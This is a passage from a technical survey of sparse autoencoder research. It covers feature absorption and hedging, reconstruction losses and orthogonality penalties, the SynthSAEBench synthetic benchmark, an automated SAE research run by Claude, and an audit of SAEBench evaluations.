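In the toy models with one latent, snap loss recovered the true feature exactly, whether the missing feature was its child or was positively or negatively correlated with it. Snap loss also removed the missing feature from the decoder bias. In the Matryoshka toy model with three parents and nine children, it removed nearly all the hedging from the inner level, and the children's latents no longer had to subtract their siblings.

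### Where it fails

Another toy model had 20 features with random correlations, and the SAE trained on it had only five latents. The five main features each occurred on about 25% of inputs and the others on about 10%. Snap loss gave much cleaner latents than squared error. When the team raised the rate of the other features to 15%, hedging remained.

Snap loss also failed when a parent never occurred without at least one of its children. The parent in this test had 14 children, each active on 2% of inputs, and its latent mixed in all 14. This could be common in language models, where a noun, for instance, is always some particular noun.

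Both failures may have the same cause. The unsquared loss protects the faithful latent only if that latent often reconstructs an input perfectly, so that any tilt spoils a perfect result. Suppose instead that every input also has an unrelated error of size r from other features that the SAE misses. The distance for Chicago is then √(r² + sin²θ), which a small tilt raises by only about θ²/2r. The cost is again proportional to θ² and the gain to θ, so some hedging always lowers the loss. In the running example, with r measured relative to the strength of one feature:

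| Unrelated error r | New York's part in the best latent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| Any, with squared error | 0.24 |

In the test with 20 features, raising the rate of the 15 minor features reduced the share of inputs that had none of them. If these features were independent, that share would fall from about 21% to 9%. In the test with 14 children, the faithful latent never perfectly reconstructed a mention of the parent.

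### The trials on language models

Chanin's team first compared squared, unsquared and snap loss in BatchTopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, and squared and snap loss in Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents. The choice of loss did not noticeably affect how much variance the SAEs explained at a given L0.

They then trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 500 million tokens, at L0 values from 20 to 80 and with five random seeds for each version. The BatchTopK SAEs used squared or unsquared error, and the Matryoshka SAEs used squared, unsquared or snap loss. The losses did not clearly differ on SAEBench's measures of absorption, concept erasure, concept detection and interpretability. The Matryoshka SAEs did better than the plain BatchTopK ones on absorption and concept detection, so at least those two tests could detect a difference between designs.

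The team's two possible explanations were that hedging in language models is too strong for snap loss to remove, or so weak that removing it has no visible effect. Another of its experiments makes the second explanation less likely for narrow SAEs. As the team extended an SAE from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64, about 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay along the new ones, compared with about 2% for random directions. The smallest level of the Matryoshka SAEs had only 128 latents, which is within this range.

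The calculation with r suggests that the two losses are nearly equivalent on language models, which is a version of the first explanation. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained at an L0 of 40 left about 30% of the variance unexplained. If an activation were the sum of 40 equally strong orthogonal features, missing 30% of its squared length would leave an error about 3.5 times the strength of one feature. At that level, unsquared error favours almost as much hedging as squared error. The trials can't settle which explanation is right, because none of the tests measured hedging directly. Chanin and colleagues later turned to balancing the levels of a Matryoshka SAE, which keeps the squared error.

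Changing the reconstruction loss also can't prevent absorption in a plain SAE, because absorption can leave the reconstruction perfect. In a Matryoshka SAE, using unsquared error could make absorption slightly worse. Full absorption of the "city" latent raises the inner level's error on New York from 1 to 2 with squared error, but only from 1 to 1.41 without the square. With the L1 weight of 0.1 from the earlier calculation, the latent would lose a fifth of its value on New York under unsquared error, instead of a tenth.

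### A penalty on similar latents

To discourage absorption, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a term that penalizes latents for having similar decoder directions:

L_orth = average over all latents i of ( max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )², with the maximum over all j ≠ i

The penalty increases with each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The two absorbing latents in the running example have decoder directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, so each adds 0.5 to the sum that the penalty averages. The faithful latents are orthogonal and add nothing.

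If the penalty forced the two decoder directions to be exactly orthogonal, the SAE could still learn f₁ − f₂ and f₁ + f₂. New York would then need one latent, but Chicago would need two, and the average number of active latents would be 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the faithful SAE. Sparsity pressure would therefore favour the faithful pair, as long as the parent occurs alone more often than with the child.

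Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so OrtSAE randomly divides the latents into eight groups at each training step and looks for neighbours only within a group. It is otherwise an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A version that computes the penalty only every fifth step worked about as well and took 4–11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the number of groups.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, at an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report that absorption fell by 0.17, or 65%, compared with BatchTopK. That implies a score of about 0.09, but in a separate test of group sizes with the same setup they report scores of 0.15 to 0.20, so the exact improvement is uncertain. Results from other layers and from a second team do support a large reduction. In the table, the layer 12 figures are averages over five seeds from Jin and colleagues, whose own penalty is C²R:

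| Design | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12, L0 100 | Gemma-2-2b, layer 20, L0 70 | Llama-3-8B, layer 20, L0 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.148 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.070 |
| C²R | 0.066 | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE's penalty removes more than half of the absorption. The nesting in Matryoshka SAEs removes more, but it also reduces reconstruction quality more. In both layer 20 tests, OrtSAE explained 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK, while the Matryoshka SAEs explained 3 to 5 points less. OrtSAE was also better than BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations, though its improvement was smaller than that of the Matryoshka SAEs.

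In one of the paper's examples, OrtSAE seems to separate two features that absorption had merged in a BatchTopK SAE. The BatchTopK latent fired only on "Queen" and was almost exactly a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royal concepts.

The benefit may be smaller on ordinary text than these scores suggest. Absorbing a common child saves more active latents than absorbing a rare one, but the penalty is the same for both, so the penalty should work best against absorption by rare children. SAEBench's absorption test gives rare words as much weight as common ones.

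### When true directions overlap

The penalty is based on the assumption that similar decoder directions are a mistake. Suppose the model's direction for "New York" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with f₁, its direction for "city in the USA". The "New York" direction is then 0.5f₁ + 0.87h, where h is orthogonal to f₁. New York activates both features, so its activation is 1.5f₁ + 0.87h, which an SAE with the orthogonal directions f₁ and h reconstructs perfectly.

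The "city" latent now fires 50% more strongly on New York than on Chicago, and the "New York" latent contributes only h. This is roughly the opposite of absorption, because the parent latent now represents part of the child feature. It does little harm to detecting American cities, but steering with the "New York" latent leaves out part of what the model uses. If we think of "New York" as "city" plus a refinement, though, h is the direction we want.

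Siblings are a clearer problem because OrtSAE penalizes any overlap between their directions, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* allows. If the true directions of New York and Los Angeles had a cosine similarity of 0.5, two orthogonal latents could at best each be 15° from their true directions. Reconstructing New York perfectly would then require the "Los Angeles" latent to fire at about a quarter of the strength of the "New York" one.

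OrtSAE's penalty has a limited weight, so it doesn't force exact orthogonality, which would be impossible for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. But Korznikov and colleagues found that the average similarity between nearest neighbours came close to that of randomly initialized latents. If the model gives related concepts similar directions, OrtSAE has probably removed some of that structure. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for C²R when distinct features have moderately aligned directions.

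Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, avoid part of this problem by changing the language model as well. They trained SAEs with an unsquared error and an orthogonality penalty, then froze the decoders. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b on mathematics problems with all its activity at one layer passing through the SAE, so the model could adapt its features to the dictionary. After they replaced a latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model correctly solved a word problem about "Aquaman". Stronger penalties didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary problems. The researchers didn't test for absorption or hedging, and the latents describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

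### Orthogonal encoders and decoders

Muchane and colleagues, whose SAE has small dictionaries attached to its general latents, use a different kind of orthogonality. They penalize any overlap between the encoder of one general latent and the decoder of another, so that if the SAE encoded its own output, one latent would not affect whether another fires.

This penalty doesn't discourage absorption. In the earlier proof, latent 1 has the encoder f₁ − δf₂ and latent 2 has the decoder f₂ + δf₁. Their dot product is δ − δ = 0. Latent 2's encoder, f₂, and latent 1's decoder, f₁, are also orthogonal. The penalty is therefore zero for every δ, from the faithful SAE to full absorption. The design's low absorption must come from something else, probably the attached dictionaries.

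### Consistency across inputs

C²R changes the assumption that an SAE should be sparse on each input separately. For each latent, it finds the nearest neighbour by decoder direction and charges the pair:

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, or zero if that similarity is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the L2 norm of latent i's activations over a batch. The sum of these norms tends to be lower when one latent consistently represents a concept than when two latents split it.

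In the running example, the sum of the norms falls slightly as δ rises to 1/3, then rises, so the norms alone don't consistently penalize absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum rises with absorption only above such a threshold, and report that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their SAEs met this condition. In this example, the similarity factor is zero for the faithful pair, so any absorption, even below the threshold, makes the whole penalty positive.

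The factor also stops C²R from merging unrelated features. When Jin and colleagues removed it, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse. With the factor, C²R reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK. C²R's absorption score was slightly lower than OrtSAE's, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to image models. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch of an image separately, so a latent for an object can be inactive on some patches in the middle of that object. The paper's loss encourages neighbouring patches to share latents, and it recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Text has no equally simple rule for which tokens should share a latent.

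### Do these penalties affect hedging?

All the penalties on similar latents compare only existing latents, but hedging involves a feature that has no latent. A "city" latent with the direction f₁ + ¼f₂ incurs no extra penalty if no other latent contains f₂. Even if two otherwise orthogonal latents both contained f₂ at 0.24 times the size of their main feature, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.05. The average OrtSAE latent on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b already has a neighbour with a similarity of 0.11. OrtSAE's penalty counts only the nearest neighbour, so it would usually not count this pair.

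There could be an indirect benefit, because an SAE that spends fewer latents on overlapping concepts has more left for missing features. Korznikov and colleagues compared an OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE and found that 9% of the OrtSAE's latents had no close match in the BatchTopK SAE, while only 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents had no close match in the OrtSAE. They don't show that the OrtSAE's unmatched latents represent features that other latents would otherwise hedge on.

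A stronger argument for OrtSAE and C²R is that they reduce absorption without adding narrow inner levels. Their hedging should therefore be closer to that of a plain SAE with 65,536 latents, the width at which Chanin and colleagues measured the least hedging, than to that of a Matryoshka SAE's smallest level. If so, they would improve on plain SAEs without increasing hedging. Korznikov and colleagues criticize Matryoshka SAEs for hedging but didn't measure it in their own design, and Jin and colleagues didn't measure it in theirs either. Hedging degree would be a suitable measure for both designs because each has only one reconstruction error, so new latents would contribute to it and could directly reduce hedging in the old ones.

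## What do tests with known features show?

Researchers who know the true features can look for both absorption and hedging in the same SAE. Absorption occurs when a latent doesn't fire on some inputs where it should, and hedging occurs when a latent's decoder direction includes parts of other features. On a language model, researchers need labelled concepts to measure absorption, and they have to train the SAE further with extra latents to measure hedging. The results are on different scales, and neither method compares a latent with the feature it should represent.

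The toy models described so far have at most a few hundred features, and nearly every paper uses its own. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, a much larger synthetic model that anyone can use to compare designs.

### A model with 16,384 features

The standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

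Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has four levels, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 features, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. To produce an activation, the program goes through three steps:

1. It decides at random which features are active, with weak correlations between them.
2. It switches off every child whose parent is inactive, and all but one of any active siblings.
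3. It gives each remaining feature a strength and adds up their directions.

On average, 34 features are active at once. Features at the top of the trees are the most common, and those outside the trees are the rarest.

A child feature's strength rises and falls with its parent's. This probably makes absorption easier, because an absorbing latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio.

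The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, since SAEs on language models also have too few. If it learned exactly the 4,096 most common features, it would have a latent for every feature in the top three levels and for 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom. Siblings are next to each other in the order of frequency, so each parent would have latents for all four of its children or for none:

| Type of feature | Number of latents | Error that the feature's own children could cause |
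|---|---|---|
| Parent whose children have latents | 992 | Absorption |
| Parent whose children have no latents | 1,696 | Hedging |
| Feature at the bottom of a tree | 1,408 | None |

The benchmark therefore creates the conditions for both errors in a single SAE.

### What F1 and MCC measure

SynthSAEBench has two main scores for how well an SAE recovers the features. F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It pairs each latent with the true feature closest to its decoder direction and treats the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two:

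F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark averages this over all latents.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely decoder directions match those of the known features. It pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

The running example of "city in the USA" and "New York" shows how the two errors affect these scores:

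| SAE | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 |
| Half absorbed (δ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fully absorbed | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Hedged, with one latent | 1 | 0.97 |

With full absorption, the "city" latent fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs it should, which lowers its F1 to 0.89. The "New York" latent is then equally close to both features, and the table counts it as a detector for New York. A hedged "city" latent still fires on the right inputs, so hedging lowers only its MCC. But partial absorption has the same effect on the scores, because F1 counts a latent as active however weakly it fires.

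A high F1 with a lower MCC could therefore mean hedging, partial absorption or something else. A low F1 is also ambiguous, because a latent can fire on the wrong inputs due to hedging between features that are correlated without a hierarchy, or due to chance overlaps between directions. Any conclusion about absorption or hedging from these two scores is an inference.

### Results for five designs

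Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with 200 million synthetic activations for each SAE and five random seeds for each setting. Their official results include these averages:

| Design | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Variance explained at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 79.2% |
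| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 83.5% |

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC overall but reconstructed activations worse than every design except L1 SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. Each design shows the same pattern on language models, which is some evidence that the synthetic model is realistic enough to be useful.

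Linear probes trained with labels to detect the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, and no SAE came close. A linear encoder can therefore extract this information from the activations, but the SAEs extract only part of it.

The comparison depends heavily on L0. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs lead BatchTopK by 0.15 in F1, but at 20 they lead by only 0.04. The 4,096 most common features have a combined L0 of about 25, so 25 should be the right setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better scores of some designs at 20 to absorption. An SAE that absorbs needs fewer active latents, so at an L0 of 25 it has to activate extra latents that shouldn't fire. Matryoshka SAEs do best at about 25, which by this reasoning suggests that they absorb less.

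At an L0 of 15, Matryoshka SAEs did worse because many of their latents almost never fired. The usual remedy is to add a loss term that trains these latents to reconstruct the error of the full SAE. Giving each level its own version of this term revived more of them, but not all.

The benchmark may also suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. It had 128 trees, and the SAEs' levels had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the smallest level had one latent for the top of each tree. Nobody could match the levels this closely to the features of a language model. Matryoshka SAEs also led in a version with deeper trees, but that version had 128 trees too.

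### More overlap, more correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much features overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, most SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected when features are harder to tell apart. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance than they did with more dimensions, even though their F1 and MCC fell.

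They conclude that Matching Pursuit fits superposition noise, the accidental overlap between unrelated directions. When an input contains a feature that has no latent, some unrelated latent will point slightly towards it by chance, and activating that latent removes a little of the remaining error. Matching Pursuit always chooses the latent that removes the most error, so it is good at finding these accidental matches. There are more of them when there are fewer dimensions. A simple linear encoder can't search this way, which may be why it is hard to improve on.

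In another test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations between features. Variance explained rose for every design except Matryoshka, an exception they attribute to dead latents, while F1 fell slightly. They see these changes as consistent with SAEs mixing correlated features to improve reconstruction. But MCC, which should be the most direct measure of such mixing, did not change consistently. The correlations may have been too weak to matter much compared with the trees and the overlap between directions, so the test provides only weak evidence of hedging.

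Making feature strengths more variable raised MCC and lowered F1 in every design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from noise. Less absorption could also contribute to the higher MCC, since absorption harms reconstruction more when strengths vary.

### A conflicting result

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also ran SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. At an L0 of 20, TopK recovered features best, scoring 0.64, followed by JumpReLU at 0.44, BatchTopK at 0.32 and Matryoshka at 0.31. They used their own training settings and a score that, unlike MCC, lets several features share a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, but the two teams' results also differ on how BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs compare with JumpReLU,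 so the ranking may depend on how researchers train the SAEs.

The team generated synthetic data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, and gave the SAEs a latent for each feature and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

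These features had no hierarchy or correlations, and there was a latent for each one. Absorption of parent features and hedging on missing ones therefore can't explain the failures. A low recovery score on SynthSAEBench could likewise have causes other than absorption and hedging.

### An automated search for better SAEs

Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes about 20 minutes, so it is practical to try many ideas. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, try ideas for improving SAEs. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas.

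Claude started from the Matryoshka SAE and made changes that raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the linear probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Three of the changes are most relevant to absorption and hedging.

Training starts with k, the number of active latents, above its target and then lowers it steadily to that target. This avoids the lasting errors that can come from starting with k too low.

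**Detached inner levels.** In a standard Matryoshka SAE, each level's latents also learn from the errors of all larger levels. Claude removed the errors of all larger levels except the outermost from this training, so the first 128 latents learn only from their own level's error and the full SAE's error.

We can estimate the effect on hedging by extending the earlier calculation for Matryoshka levels. Suppose "city in the USA" is in the level with 128 latents. Ignoring biases and sparsity, the size of New York's part in the best "city" latent depends on where New York gets its own latent:

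| Level where New York gets a latent | Standard Matryoshka | Detached inner levels |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Detaching the levels reduces hedging on features that get their latents last and increases it on those that get them early. Half the latents are in the outermost level, so the change could help overall, but the calculation can't confirm that this is why the scores improved.

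Claude found a 2010 paper on LISTA, a neural network that imitates an older iterative method for sparse coding, and adapted the network for SAEs. The adapted SAE first chooses its k latents as usual. It then subtracts their output from the activation, applies the encoder to the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to the original values, and chooses k latents again.

For example, suppose an input contains feature f at strength 1 and feature h at strength 0.25, and the budget is two latents. A third feature, g, is absent, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with f. If encoder and decoder directions are the same, the values are:

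| Latent | First pass | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| g | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| h | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first pass wrongly chooses g. The correction lowers g, because the first reconstruction contained too much of g's direction, and raises h, which was missing from that reconstruction. A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, much like Matching Pursuit.

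Claude also sorted the latents by how often they fire before assigning them to levels, an idea from Chanin. This should help put parents in earlier levels than their children. The last change, a loss that gives extra weight to badly reconstructed inputs, made little difference.

### Is the remaining gap hedging?

The improved SAE's latents fire at nearly the right times, but its decoder directions are still noticeably wrong. A reader of Chanin's post asked whether this was hedging. Chanin had expected hedging to harm the encoder too, and was surprised that an SAE with so few latents could reach such a high F1.

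To find out how high MCC could go, Chanin trained only a decoder with 4,096 latents and gave it the true feature activations, as a perfect encoder would. The decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87. Absorption therefore can't be the main cause of the gap between 0.84 and 1, because most of that gap remains even when every latent fires correctly. Chanin doubts that an SAE of this width can exceed 0.87 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

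Hedging on missing features is a plausible explanation, since the decoder can reduce squared error by including them. But it may not explain the whole gap. For example, a parent might have four children without latents, exactly one of which is always present, each equally often and as strong as the parent. The best decoder direction would then be the parent's plus a quarter of each child's, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the parent's. If this applied to all 1,696 such parents and every other latent were perfect, MCC would still be about 0.96. Random correlations with the 12,288 missing features, or noise in training, would have to account for the rest.

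The high F1 also limits how much full absorption there can be. Precision can't exceed 1, so an average F1 of 0.97 requires an average recall of at least 0.94. But only the 992 parents whose children have latents can lose cases to absorption by their children. If all the missed cases belonged to those parents, each would miss about a quarter of its cases on average.

Another researcher who had run a similar search with Claude reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than that of the probes. After encoding, the method checks each active latent and switches it off if removing it barely worsens the reconstruction. This removes about a third of the active latents. Switching latents off can't make an inactive parent latent fire, so the average recall must have been at least 0.978 before this step. On this benchmark, at least, an SAE can apparently avoid most full absorption.

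### From the benchmark to language models

Claude tried many ideas and kept those that raised the scores on one synthetic model. Chanin suspects that some of these improvements work only on that model and that some are due to chance, and planned to test the changes on synthetic models with different properties. Claude's conclusions also needed checking, since it once declared that an idea had failed when a bug had prevented the experiment from testing it.

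The first trials on language models were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at the weight of 0.3 that worked best on synthetic data, and at lower weights Chanin couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. Chanin thinks sorting latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but hasn't proved it. Testing one change properly on a language model can cost more than $1,000 in compute.

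A later design that also refines its choice of latents has done better on language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, which has no trained encoder. For each input, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is active. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, the evidence for latents with overlapping directions weakens.

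BeFOND recovered the directions of synthetic features better than ordinary SAEs, and its advantage grew as the features overlapped more. A more powerful encoder therefore doesn't have to fit noise the way Matching Pursuit does. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, BeFOND beat BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at detecting concepts and at RAVEL, the fact-editing test. It kept improving up to 524,000 latents, while the other designs mostly leveled off.

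But BeFOND's loss still seems to reward both errors. It includes squared error, which favours hedging when latents are missing. It also includes a penalty on active latents, calculated as if they were independent. With the firing rates of the running example and perfect reconstruction, this penalty averages 1.10 bits per input for the faithful dictionary and 1.01 bits for the absorbing one. The gains come from better inference and learning, and they don't show that BeFOND avoids absorption or hedging.

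### How reliable are the tests on language models?

Researchers can also use known features to check SAE evaluations. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench evaluations, testing whether each one's scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, distinguish different SAEs and agree with the ground truth on synthetic data.

The two erasure tests, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), did badly. In both, the researcher chooses how many latents to switch off, and 10 is standard.

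| Check | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Variation when repeated on one Gemma Scope SAE, 10 latents | 39% of the average score | 4% of the average score |
| Rank correlation with MCC on synthetic data, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation with MCC on synthetic data, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.64 |
| Change during training, 500 latents | Falls | Falls |

With 10 latents, SCR also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across versions of the synthetic model. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

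The other tests did better. The most reliable was a newer version of the concept-detection test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But most tests could tell SAEs apart only when they were very different. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner levels each training step used, with three random seeds for each version. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the four versions: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two scores from the newer concept-detection test and one from RAVEL. On nine of the 34 scores, a different version scored best with each seed.

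Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

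### What remains of the case for nesting

The audit weakens an important part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Their strong results on the erasure tests had suggested that nesting removes more distortion than its inner levels add through hedging, but those tests may be unreliable.

The evidence on absorption is less affected. Several teams found far less absorption with nesting, and noise between runs is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap. However, Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality, so its reliability is still unknown.

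A low absorption score can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues at first found little absorption in SAEs with ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty. After they improved the training method, these SAEs absorbed more than any other design. The team thinks the early scores were low because many latents were dead, which in effect made the SAEs narrower. Researchers should therefore check for dead latents before crediting a design with reducing absorption, especially for Matryoshka SAEs, which had many dead latents at low L0 on SynthSAEBench.

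The more reliable tests could still miss some hedging. Those for concept detection and interpretability use only the encoder, so they wouldn't detect any hedging that remains in the decoder after training has balanced it out of the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, the scores on these tests didn't change, but the score on RAVEL, which does depend on the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Matryoshka SAEs did well on RAVEL in SAEBench. Although RAVEL doesn't measure hedging itself, this result is better evidence than the erasure tests that hedging doesn't cancel out the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs.
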